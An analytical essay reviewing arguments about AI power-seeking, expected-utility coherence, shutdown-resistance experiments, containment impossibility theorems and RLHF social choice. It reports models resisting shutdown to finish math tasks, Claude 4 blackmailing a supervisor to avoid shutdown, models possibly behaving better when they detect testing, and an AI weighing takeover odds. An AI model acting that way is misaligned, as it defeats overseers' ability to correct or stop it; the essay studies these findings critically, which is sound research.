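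Most real choices are harder to compare, because each option rules out something that another allows. Suppose some friends choose between four restaurants by drawing a slip of paper from a hat. They let one of them, Anna, either remove a restaurant from the hat or add two more slips for one restaurant. If she removes one, each of the others has a chance of a third. If she adds the slips, her choice has three slips out of six, so its chance is a half, and each of the others has a chance of a sixth. Which option gives her more power? The table shows her chance of a restaurant she likes:

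| Anna's taste | She removes a restaurant | She adds two slips |
|---|---|---|
| Likes three of the restaurants, dislikes one | 100% | 83% |
| Likes one, dislikes three | 33% | 50% |

Shuffling the restaurants does not help, because the answer depends on how many she likes, not which ones. Tarsney uses an example with this structure to prove that no ranking of all possible situations by power can reliably predict which of two situations an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. To predict that, we need to know something about how easily such agents are satisfied.

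This difficulty disappears if an agent can get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. Anna would want to choose the restaurant herself whatever her taste. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, but the agent must also consider the risk of failing to get it. Suppose it values success at 1 and failure at 0. If it expects to get 0.9 by cooperating with people, it should attempt a takeover only if the chance of success is above 90%. If it expects only 0.05, any chance above 5% is enough. The forecast therefore depends on how well the agent expects to do without seizing power and on its chance of success, neither of which we can learn by counting goals.

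Tarsney expects convergence to predict much less in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for absolute power and seeking power is usually risky. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that an agent, like most countries, may want some power but not badly enough to destroy everybody else for it. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random, or close to it.

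### What trained systems have done

People can also test trained systems directly. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reviews the best-known experiments on whether AI systems resist shutdown, most of which became public in 2025. In one, Jeremy Schlatter and his colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of math problems. Partway through, the researchers told them that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut the models down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

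Thorstad is not surprised that the models resisted shutdown, because the researchers had told them to complete a task and given them no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. But Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown for the same reason. The experiment supports the plain version of instrumental convergence, in which a system working towards a goal may avoid shutdown because shutdown gets in the way. It provides no evidence about most possible goals, because thirteen similarly trained models from a few companies are not a random sample.

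The models also responded to instructions. When the researchers told them to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% only when they told it that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction". In the theorems, an instruction matters only if it changes the agent's rewards or options. These models seem to treat instructions as part of what they are trying to do, so the wording matters a great deal.

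Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, tested the wording further on three leading models. Resistance disappeared when they explained that the models could comply by asking for the next problem. It also disappeared when they gave the reason for the shutdown, that the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A system that valued its own survival should have resisted more after learning this. Confusion about what the researchers wanted better explains the remaining resistance in those models.

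Thorstad adds that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, which other researchers already consider unusually risky. Grok 4 does account for most of the resistance when the models are told to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, all three of the most capable models resisted, and developers can't count on somebody having written the right instruction in advance. His stronger objection is that solving a few extra mathematics problems harms nobody, so the experiment can't show what a system would do if resisting shutdown meant a catastrophe.

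In an experiment that Anthropic reported in 2025, its model Claude 4 had access to invented emails from which it could work out that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. This refutes the claim that ordinary training never produces such behaviour. It doesn't show how often a model would do this outside the experiment, because the researchers had supplied both a motive and the means.

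Even if a model blackmailed a real person, that would not confirm the power-seeking theorems. The model might do it to finish a task without valuing power in general, and blackmailing one supervisor is a much smaller act than disempowering humanity.

Good behaviour in an experiment is also hard to interpret, because a model might behave better when it recognises a test. Researchers could compare runs in which the model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

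## Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

Experiments on today's models don't establish what much more capable systems will do. A sound coherence argument would help, because its conclusion would apply to every sufficiently capable agent, however people had trained it.

One strategy *dominates* another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, set out the usual argument like this:

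1. There are theorems showing that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AI systems as maximising expected utility.

People who use the argument often add that such systems will probably show instrumental convergence, for example by resisting shutdown. The argument's conclusion is an "as if" claim, like Friedman's claim that expert billiard players make their shots as if they knew the mathematical formulas.

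### The theorem and its axioms

The theorem people cite most often comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between *lotteries*, which give each possible outcome some probability. (A certain outcome is a lottery with one prize.) We can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four axioms:

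- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z with the same odds.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when the chance of Z is small enough, and worse than Y when the chance of X is small enough.

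The utilities come from the agent's own choices. Suppose Maria likes a concert best, then a film, then an evening at home. Give the concert a utility of 1 and the evening at home 0. If she is indifferent between the film and a 70% chance of the concert (with home as the alternative), the film has a utility of 0.7. Now offer her a coin toss between the film and home. Independence lets us replace the film with the gamble she finds equally good, so the toss is worth the same to her as a 35% chance of the concert. Its utility is therefore 0.35, which is also its expected utility:

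½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0 = 0.35

People break these axioms. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both, so anyone who followed the independence axiom and preferred the certain $1 million would also prefer the 11% chance of $1 million.

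Nothing in the theorem is about dominated strategies. If an agent breaks an axiom, it follows that we cannot represent it as maximising expected utility, but not that it will lose anything. Thornley went through the other results that people cite and found that none of them supplies the first premise either:

| Result | What it shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Savage's theorem, Bolker-Jeffrey theorem | Preferences that meet certain axioms fit expected utility | Any link to dominated strategies |
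| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Any limit on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain axioms behave like probabilities | Any limit on preferences, or link to dominated strategies |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | A reason to expect complete and transitive preferences, which it assumes |

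The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that a capable agent must maximise expected utility. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, which is a large part of what the argument has to establish. Judd's argument about capital taxes had a somewhat similar problem, because his assumption that the economy settles down contained most of his conclusion.

Omohundro, who seems to have brought the claim into AI safety, offered his own derivation of it from the absence of "vulnerabilities". Thornley objects that this derivation overlooks completeness and continuity. The derivation also simplifies a 1987 paper by Green, who argued only for the independence axiom and assumed the others.

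### A money pump for incomplete preferences

Philosophers often defend the axioms with *money pumps*, series of trades that leave an agent worse off by its own standards even though it knew in advance what it would be offered. Omohundro's driver, who circles between Memphis, Chicago and New York, is the standard example of how intransitive preferences can hurt an agent. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book with money pumps for all four axioms, but the ones for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. Much of the money-pump case for the axioms therefore depends on whether an agent with incomplete preferences must lose out.

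People can choose between two options without preferring one or being indifferent, so an agent that always has to choose something may still have incomplete preferences. Suppose Maria has a job offer in Lisbon at €50,000 a year and another in Oslo, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, an extra €1,000 from Lisbon would make her prefer Lisbon. If she still prefers neither job after the increase, she has a *preferential gap* between them, and her preferences are incomplete.

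Call the Lisbon job A, the Oslo job B, and the Lisbon job at €49,000 A−. Maria prefers A to A−, but has a gap between B and each of them. She can accept A now, or turn it down and then choose between B and A−. Her preferences allow her to turn down A, since she doesn't prefer it to B, and then to choose A−, since she doesn't prefer B to it. If she does both, she ends up in Lisbon with €1,000 a year less than she could have had. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump of this form in 1997.

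Maria's preferences allow this loss but don't make it inevitable. Thornley proposes that she follow a rule of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has turned down A, the rule excludes A−, so she takes B, which isn't worse than A. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred A− to B.

The rule won't force Maria to take something she likes less in other cases, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can look ahead. Suppose she can take A, or go on to choose between B and C. The rule would cause trouble if it excluded B for being worse than A, and C were even worse than B. But by transitivity C would then also be worse than A, so Maria would have seen that both later options were worse and taken A at the start. If she loses money because an offer surprises her, the fault is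 in her information rather than her preferences.

John Wentworth had suggested a stricter rule, under which an agent trades only for something it prefers to what it has. Maria would then refuse to swap the Lisbon job for Oslo, which protects her from ending up with A−. But she would also miss out if she could later have traded the Oslo job for Lisbon at €51,000.

Thornley's rule also had to be revised. Suppose Maria turns down €50 in favour of a lottery ticket, the ticket loses, and somebody then offers her €49. The original rule would require her to refuse, because €49 is worse than the €50 she turned down. After a reader raised a similar example, Thornley limited the rule to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice.

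Gustafsson gives a stronger money pump, in which incomplete preferences seem to force an agent to accept a loss. It assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still open, so Maria cannot treat the €50,000 she passed up as a reason to reject the €49,000 job. Whether or not this is a sound principle of rationality, it is a doubtful prediction about AI, because a system that remembers earlier offers can let them influence its choices.

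Each time an agent following the rule refuses an option, it limits what it can choose later, so after many varied choices it will act as if its preferences were complete. Thornley accepts this, but says it might take a very long time or never happen. If it did happen, it would partly support the coherence argument, since that argument is about how we can represent an agent's behaviour. We still could not work out the agent's utility function in advance, because it would depend partly on how the agent happened to settle its early choices.

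### Is the title too strong?

Many comments on Thornley's post were about its title. One reader compared it to a post called "There are no voting impossibility theorems" that questioned Arrow's assumptions and then accused everyone who had cited Arrow of a mistake. On any ordinary reading, von Neumann and Morgenstern did prove a theorem about coherence. Thornley replied that people could use the phrase "coherence theorem" however they liked, but that theorems of the kind the first premise requires still did not exist. The title overstates his case, since it is true only on his definition of the phrase, but his objection to the premise does not depend on the title.

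He denies even the weak claim that every agent that isn't an expected utility maximiser would follow a dominated strategy in at least one situation. His argument doesn't rely on a powerful AI breaking an axiom in some trivial matter that never comes up. Some readers thought it did, and objected that he was attacking a position nobody held.

Another reader defended the theorems as useful in both directions. If the axioms seem reasonable, we have a reason to accept the conclusion, but if the conclusion seems too strong, we must reject at least one axiom. Merton Miller used his irrelevance theorem in much the same way, to find out where financing matters. Someone who wants to build an AI that does not maximise expected utility knows that it must violate at least one of four axioms, and Thornley's rule suggests that it would lose little by violating completeness. Thornley has since proposed incomplete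 preferences as a way to keep AI systems willing to let people shut them down. But a preferential gap doesn't make an agent safe in general. An AI could be undecided between two uses for a power station and still prefer either to leaving it under human control.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2025), Adam Bales, one of the philosophers who reviewed the case for catastrophic risk, also rejects the argument. He concludes that the need to avoid exploitation does not show that advanced AI will act as if it maximised expected utility. But he thinks working out why the argument fails helps us decide how to model such systems.

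### Any behaviour maximises something

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah worried that the conclusion of the coherence argument is true of everything, which is almost the opposite of Thornley's view that it may be false. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates Shah's point with a creature that only twitches on the ground.

We can list what a twitching creature would do next for every possible history of the world so far, and define a utility function that gives it 1 point whenever it does what is on the list and 0 otherwise. The creature gets the highest possible score by twitching exactly as it does. We can construct such a function for a thermostat, a chess champion or Omohundro's driver. So if all we know about an agent is that some utility function fits its behaviour, we cannot infer that it will gather resources or resist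 shutdown.

Whether an agent has been money-pumped depends on what counts as an outcome. Going round in circles wastes the driver's petrol if he cares only about which city he is in, but not if he enjoys the tour. Grace imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a passenger who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home. In the discussion of his post, Thornley makes a similar point about an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. The agent has a reason to stop if it cares about flavours, but may have none if it cares about sequences of trades.

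The word "outcome" shifts between two meanings here, which is the kind of slippage Romer complained about. If outcomes are cities or sums of money, maximising expected utility rules out much behaviour, but a real agent may care about something else. We can always find a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour if outcomes are whole histories of the world, but it predicts nothing. A writer who treats outcomes as whole histories to show that every capable agent is a maximiser, and as things like cities or money to warn that maximisers are dangerous, has changed the meaning of "outcome" partway through the argument.

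The gap would close if we also assumed that the agent cares about results in the world some time after it acts. This may well be true of AI agents that developers reward for completing long tasks. But the theorems allow preferences of any kind, so the evidence for this assumption has to come from how developers train them.

### Pressure towards coherence

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but she thinks it matters more which behaviour is likely. Shah's construction shows only that coherence never reduces the probability of a behaviour to zero.

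She also distinguishes between looking coherent and being coherent. Suppose there are two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happily talking. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. An observer sees two stationary cars, but the second is much more likely to drive off once the couple settle their argument.

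An AI system could have a similar internal conflict. Grace describes an assistant that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought. If the assistant is really trying to save money and get a good membership, but weighs those aims differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change, even though some utility function favours exactly this sequence.

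The pressure to change could come from the agent itself, from its developers, or from competition with more coherent agents. Grace expects the result to resemble the original agent with less internal conflict. If an agent is sometimes willing to trade ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen, it will probably settle on about twelve, rather than come to value one particular sequence of trades. It will then waste less effort working against itself and pursue its goals more forcefully.

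Nobody knows how strong this pressure is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary also by Grace, lists conditions that must hold before the pressure changes an agent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely loss must be large enough to bother with, the agent must treat the loss as a reason to become coherent, and it must be able to alter its preferences. Humans still fail Allais's test after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, but this is only weak evidence about AI, because developers can change a system much faster than evolution changes a species.

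Grace's argument is persuasive about circular preferences and shifting weights, which cause the agent losses. It is weaker for preferential gaps. If Maria follows Thornley's rule, her gaps never lead her into a dominated strategy, so she has no such losses to push her towards complete preferences. The pressure to avoid losses could therefore remove an AI's circular preferences without making it an expected utility maximiser.

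### How little maximisation implied for markets

Economists had a comparable surprise in the early 1970s. They had long assumed that each consumer maximises utility, and many hoped this would give market demand a predictable shape. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that the assumption puts almost no restriction on that shape.

Their theorem is about *excess demand*, the amount of each good that people want minus the amount they already own. If everybody maximises utility within a budget, total excess demand changes with prices without sudden jumps, and doubling every price leaves it the same. Its total value across all goods is zero, because people pay for what they buy by selling what they own. In Debreu's version, these are practically the only restrictions. For any function with these three properties, there is an economy of ordinary utility maximisers, with no more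 consumers than goods, whose excess demand matches the function as long as no price gets too close to zero.

One odd possibility is that people want more of a good when its price rises. Suppose a farmer owns 10 kilos of wheat, and a weaver owns 10 metres of cloth, which costs 1 a metre. The farmer wants one metre of cloth with each kilo of wheat, and the weaver wants four. The price of wheat then has this effect:

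| Price of wheat | Farmer wants | Weaver wants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a kilo | 5 kilos | 2 kilos | 7 kilos |
| 4 a kilo | 8 kilos | 1.25 kilos | 9.25 kilos |

Both people maximise utility within their budgets. The higher price makes the farmer richer, and this outweighs the weaver's cutback. More complicated economies can have several sets of prices at which supply equals demand, and individual maximisation does not guarantee that a market will reach any of them.

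The parallel with AI is close but not exact. An economist who knows what one consumer could afford on each occasion can sometimes show that the consumer is not maximising any fixed utility function over goods. The restrictions that make this possible disappear when economists see only the total demand of many consumers. In Shah's construction, they disappear even for a single agent, because nobody has fixed what its preferences are about. In both cases, people had attributed to maximisation predictions that came from further assumptions, about incomes and tastes in a market or about the goals of an AI.

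Maximisation was still useful to economists after the theorem, but they now had a reason to look for more information. In 1996 Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed that market data can contradict the theory if economists also know each person's income. For AI, the corresponding step is to find out what a system's preferences are about and how consistent they are.

### Measuring coherence in language models

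Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure this directly. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two they preferred. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked many questions several times, swapping the order of the options, and recorded how often the models chose each one.

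They then fitted a utility model that gives each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ([μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)])

where Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If *x* is 1 point better on average and each outcome has a variance of ½, the language model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

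Larger models fitted this pattern better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes produced a circular preference, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. The value that larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

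This is good evidence that a language model's stated preferences are not a random jumble, but much weaker evidence that they are complete. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a proxy for completeness, meaning how confidently a model chooses the same option when they vary the question. But a model that may answer only "A" or "B" cannot report a preferential gap, just as Maria would have to name a city if she were allowed only one word. A better test would be to improve one option slightly and see whether that settles the choice.

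One of their own results suggests a different kind of incoherence. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and larger sums later, and found that GPT-4o's answers fitted *hyperbolic* discounting, in which value falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Hyperbolic curves fitted larger models better. Suppose an agent values money due in *n* months at 1/(1 + *n*/2) of its face value:

| When it chooses | Value of $1,000 in month 12 | Value of $1,200 in month 13 |
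|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | $143 | $160 |
| Month 12 | $1,000 | $800 |

At the start, the agent would pay a small fee to swap the $1,000 for the $1,200. A year later, it would pay another fee to swap back. It ends up with the original $1,000, less two fees, so this is a money pump. The pump works only if the agent keeps applying the same discount curve as time passes, and asking it questions on a single occasion cannot show whether it does.

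It is also unclear how far these answers describe what a model would do. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly. The result could reflect a hidden preference or the way the model handles an artificial question.

### Does "incoherent" mean inconsistent?

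Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes instead of preferences. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far a model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has bias but no variance. The researchers define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error.

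In the models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning. It was higher on questions that took more reasoning, which tend to be harder, and when a model reasoned for longer than usual on the same question, although the model's accuracy was about the same in that case. Model size had a mixed effect. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones were less incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy.

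Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This would be reassuring about one kind of risk, but the measure makes the conclusion easy to misread. Here are two imaginary models:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 8 | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Larger model | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

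The larger model is more "incoherent" by this definition, yet its answers vary half as much and its error is a fifth as large. The critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper and its publicity switched between the technical and ordinary meanings of "incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, agreed that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy and apologised for them, but defended the paper itself. He and his colleagues also made explicit that their measure is variance's share of the error. They replaced "incoherence", the term in the conference abstract, with "error-incoherence" in the current text, which is the kind of correction Romer wanted from the growth theorists.

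*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that some of that paper's results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models tested, so they cannot support a conclusion about those models.

Hägele and colleagues also argue from theory that we should not expect AI systems to be optimisers without considerable effort, because systems that optimise a fixed goal are an extremely small share of all possible systems. Like the counting arguments for AI risk, this argument leaves out how likely training is to produce such a system.

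The results of Hägele and colleagues do not contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues, because a model can have stable preferences between outcomes and still make erratic mistakes on a hard physics problem. Both groups tested models from 2025 or earlier. Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging several attempts divides the variance by the number of attempts, so averaging ten leaves a tenth of it. An agent can use this method to answer a question, but usually not to take an action it cannot undo.

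They also chose tasks with clear right answers, where they saw little risk that the training target itself was wrong. They expect bias to dominate as models become more capable if developers reward the wrong thing. Such a model would reliably do what its training rewarded instead of what its developers wanted, and its error-incoherence would be close to zero.

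## Do impossibility theorems show that AI cannot be aligned or contained?

An impossibility theorem, like a coherence argument, would apply to systems that nobody has built yet, so a single theorem might seem able to settle whether people can make AI safe. Writers have tried to settle this with theorems about computation, voting, and the geometry of neural networks.

### From the halting problem to harm

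The *halting problem* is the problem of telling whether a program will ever stop. Turing's theorem is that no predictor can get this right for every program. To prove it, suppose such a predictor exists. We can then write a program called Contrary, which runs the predictor on Contrary's own code and does the opposite. Contrary loops forever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stops if the prediction is that it will loop forever. The prediction is wrong either way, so the predictor cannot exist.

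In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to nearly every question about what programs do. Unless the answer is the same for all programs, no program can answer such a question correctly for every program. For example, no program can always tell whether a given program will ever print the letter X. Rice's result does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether the code is longer than a thousand lines.

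Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the same reasoning to harm. Suppose a program called Harm could always tell whether a given program will harm people. Take any program *T*, cut off from the outside world so that it can't hurt anyone, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run *T*.
2. Harm humans.

The new program reaches its second step only if *T* stops, so it is harmful exactly when *T* stops. Anyone with Harm could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

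The derivation is correct. To apply it to a superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that such a machine must be able to run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the problem of containing it.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* first appeared as a preprint in 2016, five years before the published version, which is more careful. The abstract now calls "total containment" impossible, where the preprint had "such containment", and a new note explains that some programs are predictable even though not all are. The published version also concedes that approximate answers with a very small error rate may be good enough in practice. But the title stayed the same, and many press reports said the paper showed that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences.

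### What "contained" means in the proof

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment more narrowly than the usual sense of keeping something from doing damage outside. They call a machine containable if some control stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm *and allows it to act otherwise*. A sealed box would prevent the harm, but it would not count as containment by this definition because it would also block everything useful.

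So the theorem rules out a gatekeeper that always gives an answer, never admits a harmful program and never refuses a harmless one. A gatekeeper can meet the first two conditions by refusing every program it cannot prove safe. It will still make errors, as the theorem requires, but they will all be refusals of harmless programs. Whether people would accept this gatekeeper depends on how many useful programs it refuses, which the theorem doesn't establish.

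*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, makes the related objection that a program which prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers likewise want to know about a particular program. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is pessimistic about confining powerful AI, notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs".

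The assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run any program is meant to close this gap. CSER replies that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. This reply is somewhat weaker now that AI agents routinely write and run code. But the ability to run any program implies very little about what a system will do. An ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, and what it does still depends on which program its owner starts. Developers can also restrict what an agent runs, for instance by limiting how long its code can run and blocking its network access.

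Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated their argument with busy beavers, but later work undercut the example. A *busy beaver* is the program that leaves the most marks on its tape among all programs of a given size that eventually stop. No general method can find busy beavers of every size. In 2021 the five-state champion was a program that runs for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody could prove that the roughly 40 remaining rivals would never stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of these cases and checked the proof by computer. The general problem remains undecidable, and larger cases soon become far harder. For example, a six-state program known by 2010 takes more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps to stop.

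Other writers draw much stronger conclusions from the same mathematics. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) infers from the halting problem that computers inherently cannot predict the outcome of their algorithms before running them. But many algorithms have predictable outcomes, such as one that only prints "I am not dangerous". *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* adds Gödel's incompleteness theorem and concludes that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. However, a system can be predictable in the ways people care about even if some questions about it are undecidable. CSER accepts that complex AI systems may be unpredictable in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk, but the evidence for this unpredictability comes from experience with complex software rather than from Turing's proof.

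### Programs that people can check

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, but they want developers to build systems whose safety follows from the design. In their simplest example, a network is given a picture and should output the probability that it shows a cat, but it could output 1.3. Testing the network on a million pictures would not rule this out. Developers could instead add a final step that turns anything above 1 into 1 and anything below 0 into 0, which keeps the output in range however complicated the network is.

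The same method works for any rule that a program can check. A second program, the *judge*, checks each output, and the system replaces any output that fails with a fixed harmless response. As long as the network and the judge always halt, the combined system's output passes the check on every input. For this reason Melo and colleagues want AI systems that are certain to halt, for example because a counter stops them after a set number of steps. An agent that calls a language model repeatedly may never halt unless its outer loop also has a limit.

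They also claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable, which is false in general. Take any program *T* and write another that, given a number *n*, runs *T* for *n* steps and prints "bad" if *T* has stopped by then and "good" if it hasn't. This program halts on every input, but deciding whether it will ever print "bad" means solving the halting problem for *T*. Their claim holds if the input also has a maximum size, because somebody could then in principle try every input. In practice there are far too many inputs to try. A message of 40 characters, at 8 bits each, can take 2³²⁰ forms, or about 2 followed by 96 zeros.

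The judge avoids this difficulty because it only has to examine outputs that actually occur. But it guarantees only the property it checks. It is easy to program a check that an output is between 0 and 1, but hard to program one that it harms nobody, and Melo and colleagues leave that second problem to others. The method also needs a response that is harmless in every situation. A chatbot can fall back on declining to answer, but an autopilot has no equivalent because it can't just stop flying the plane.

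Mathematical proofs can cover far more inputs than anyone could test. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic and Theorem, 2026) reports that the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of odd inputs.

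EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of the project's test entry points and show that the program will exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives an idea of the labour involved. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) described a machine-checked proof about a complete program running under Linux on x86, a widely used processor family that is harder to model than the RISC-V design in Anthropic's proofs.

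Alfonseca and colleagues dismissed formal verification as a way to contain superintelligence because it worked only for "highly restricted classes of programs and inputs". That description now looks out of date, since verification covers everyday libraries and inputs of up to half a billion bits. Their deeper point still holds, which is that "does not harm humans", unlike "does not crash", has no exact definition. Somebody could prove that the code running a neural network never crashes without learning anything about what the network will tell its users.

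### Arrow's theorem and human feedback

Even if developers could prove that a system follows people's preferences, they would have to decide what to do when people disagree. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, reviewers compare a language model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, treats this as an election and applies Arrow's theorem to it. He concludes that there is no unique voting rule for aligning AI democratically. One of his examples has reviewers with these preferences between three answers:

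| Share of reviewers | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | A | B | C |
| 45% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

B has the most first choices. But if we drop C, which has the fewest, its supporters move to A, and A beats B by 55% to 45%. (Mishra attributes each result to the wrong rule, but he is right that the rules disagree.) This disagreement is a good reason for developers to publish the rule they use, as he recommends. The example is enough to support that recommendation without Arrow's theorem.

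His stronger claim, that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible, relies on a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen. In Sen's example, a prude and a lewd man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, then to read it himself. If each man's preference decides whether he reads it himself, "nobody reads it" ranks above "the prude reads it", and "the lewd man reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". But both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, so the ranking goes in a circle.

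Mishra's own version, about three statements on a political party, doesn't produce the conflict. Both reviewers rank the third statement above the first. One of them has the right to choose the second over the third, so the second wins and nothing contradicts it. Sen's theorem is still correct, but it shows only that conflict arises for some combinations of preferences. Users who agree with each other can all get what they want, so the theorem doesn't support Mishra's claim that any AI built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect.

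Sen's conflict also depends on people caring about what others read. A society can avoid it by ignoring those preferences and letting everyone choose for themselves. That is easier for a chatbot than for a government, because a chatbot can give different people different answers. Mishra similarly recommends a family of models for particular groups. This may be a good idea, but it helps only if the members of each group disagree less, because the theorems still apply to small groups. Sen's applies to any two people, and so does Arrow's if they have three options.

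Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start from the same theorem but use it very differently. Arrow's result led other researchers to study the effects of weakening each of his conditions, and Conitzer and colleagues want developers to draw on that work when they combine feedback. Standard RLHF already gives up one of the conditions, independence. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023 that, when reviewers differ in ways the training ignores, RLHF can rank answers as the Borda count would. That method awards points for each place in a ranking, and it violates independence.

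Another option is to ask how strongly people feel, which Arrow's rankings leave out. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat rank three answers in a circle, but also rate them out of 10:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Cat | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **16** | **19** | **12** |

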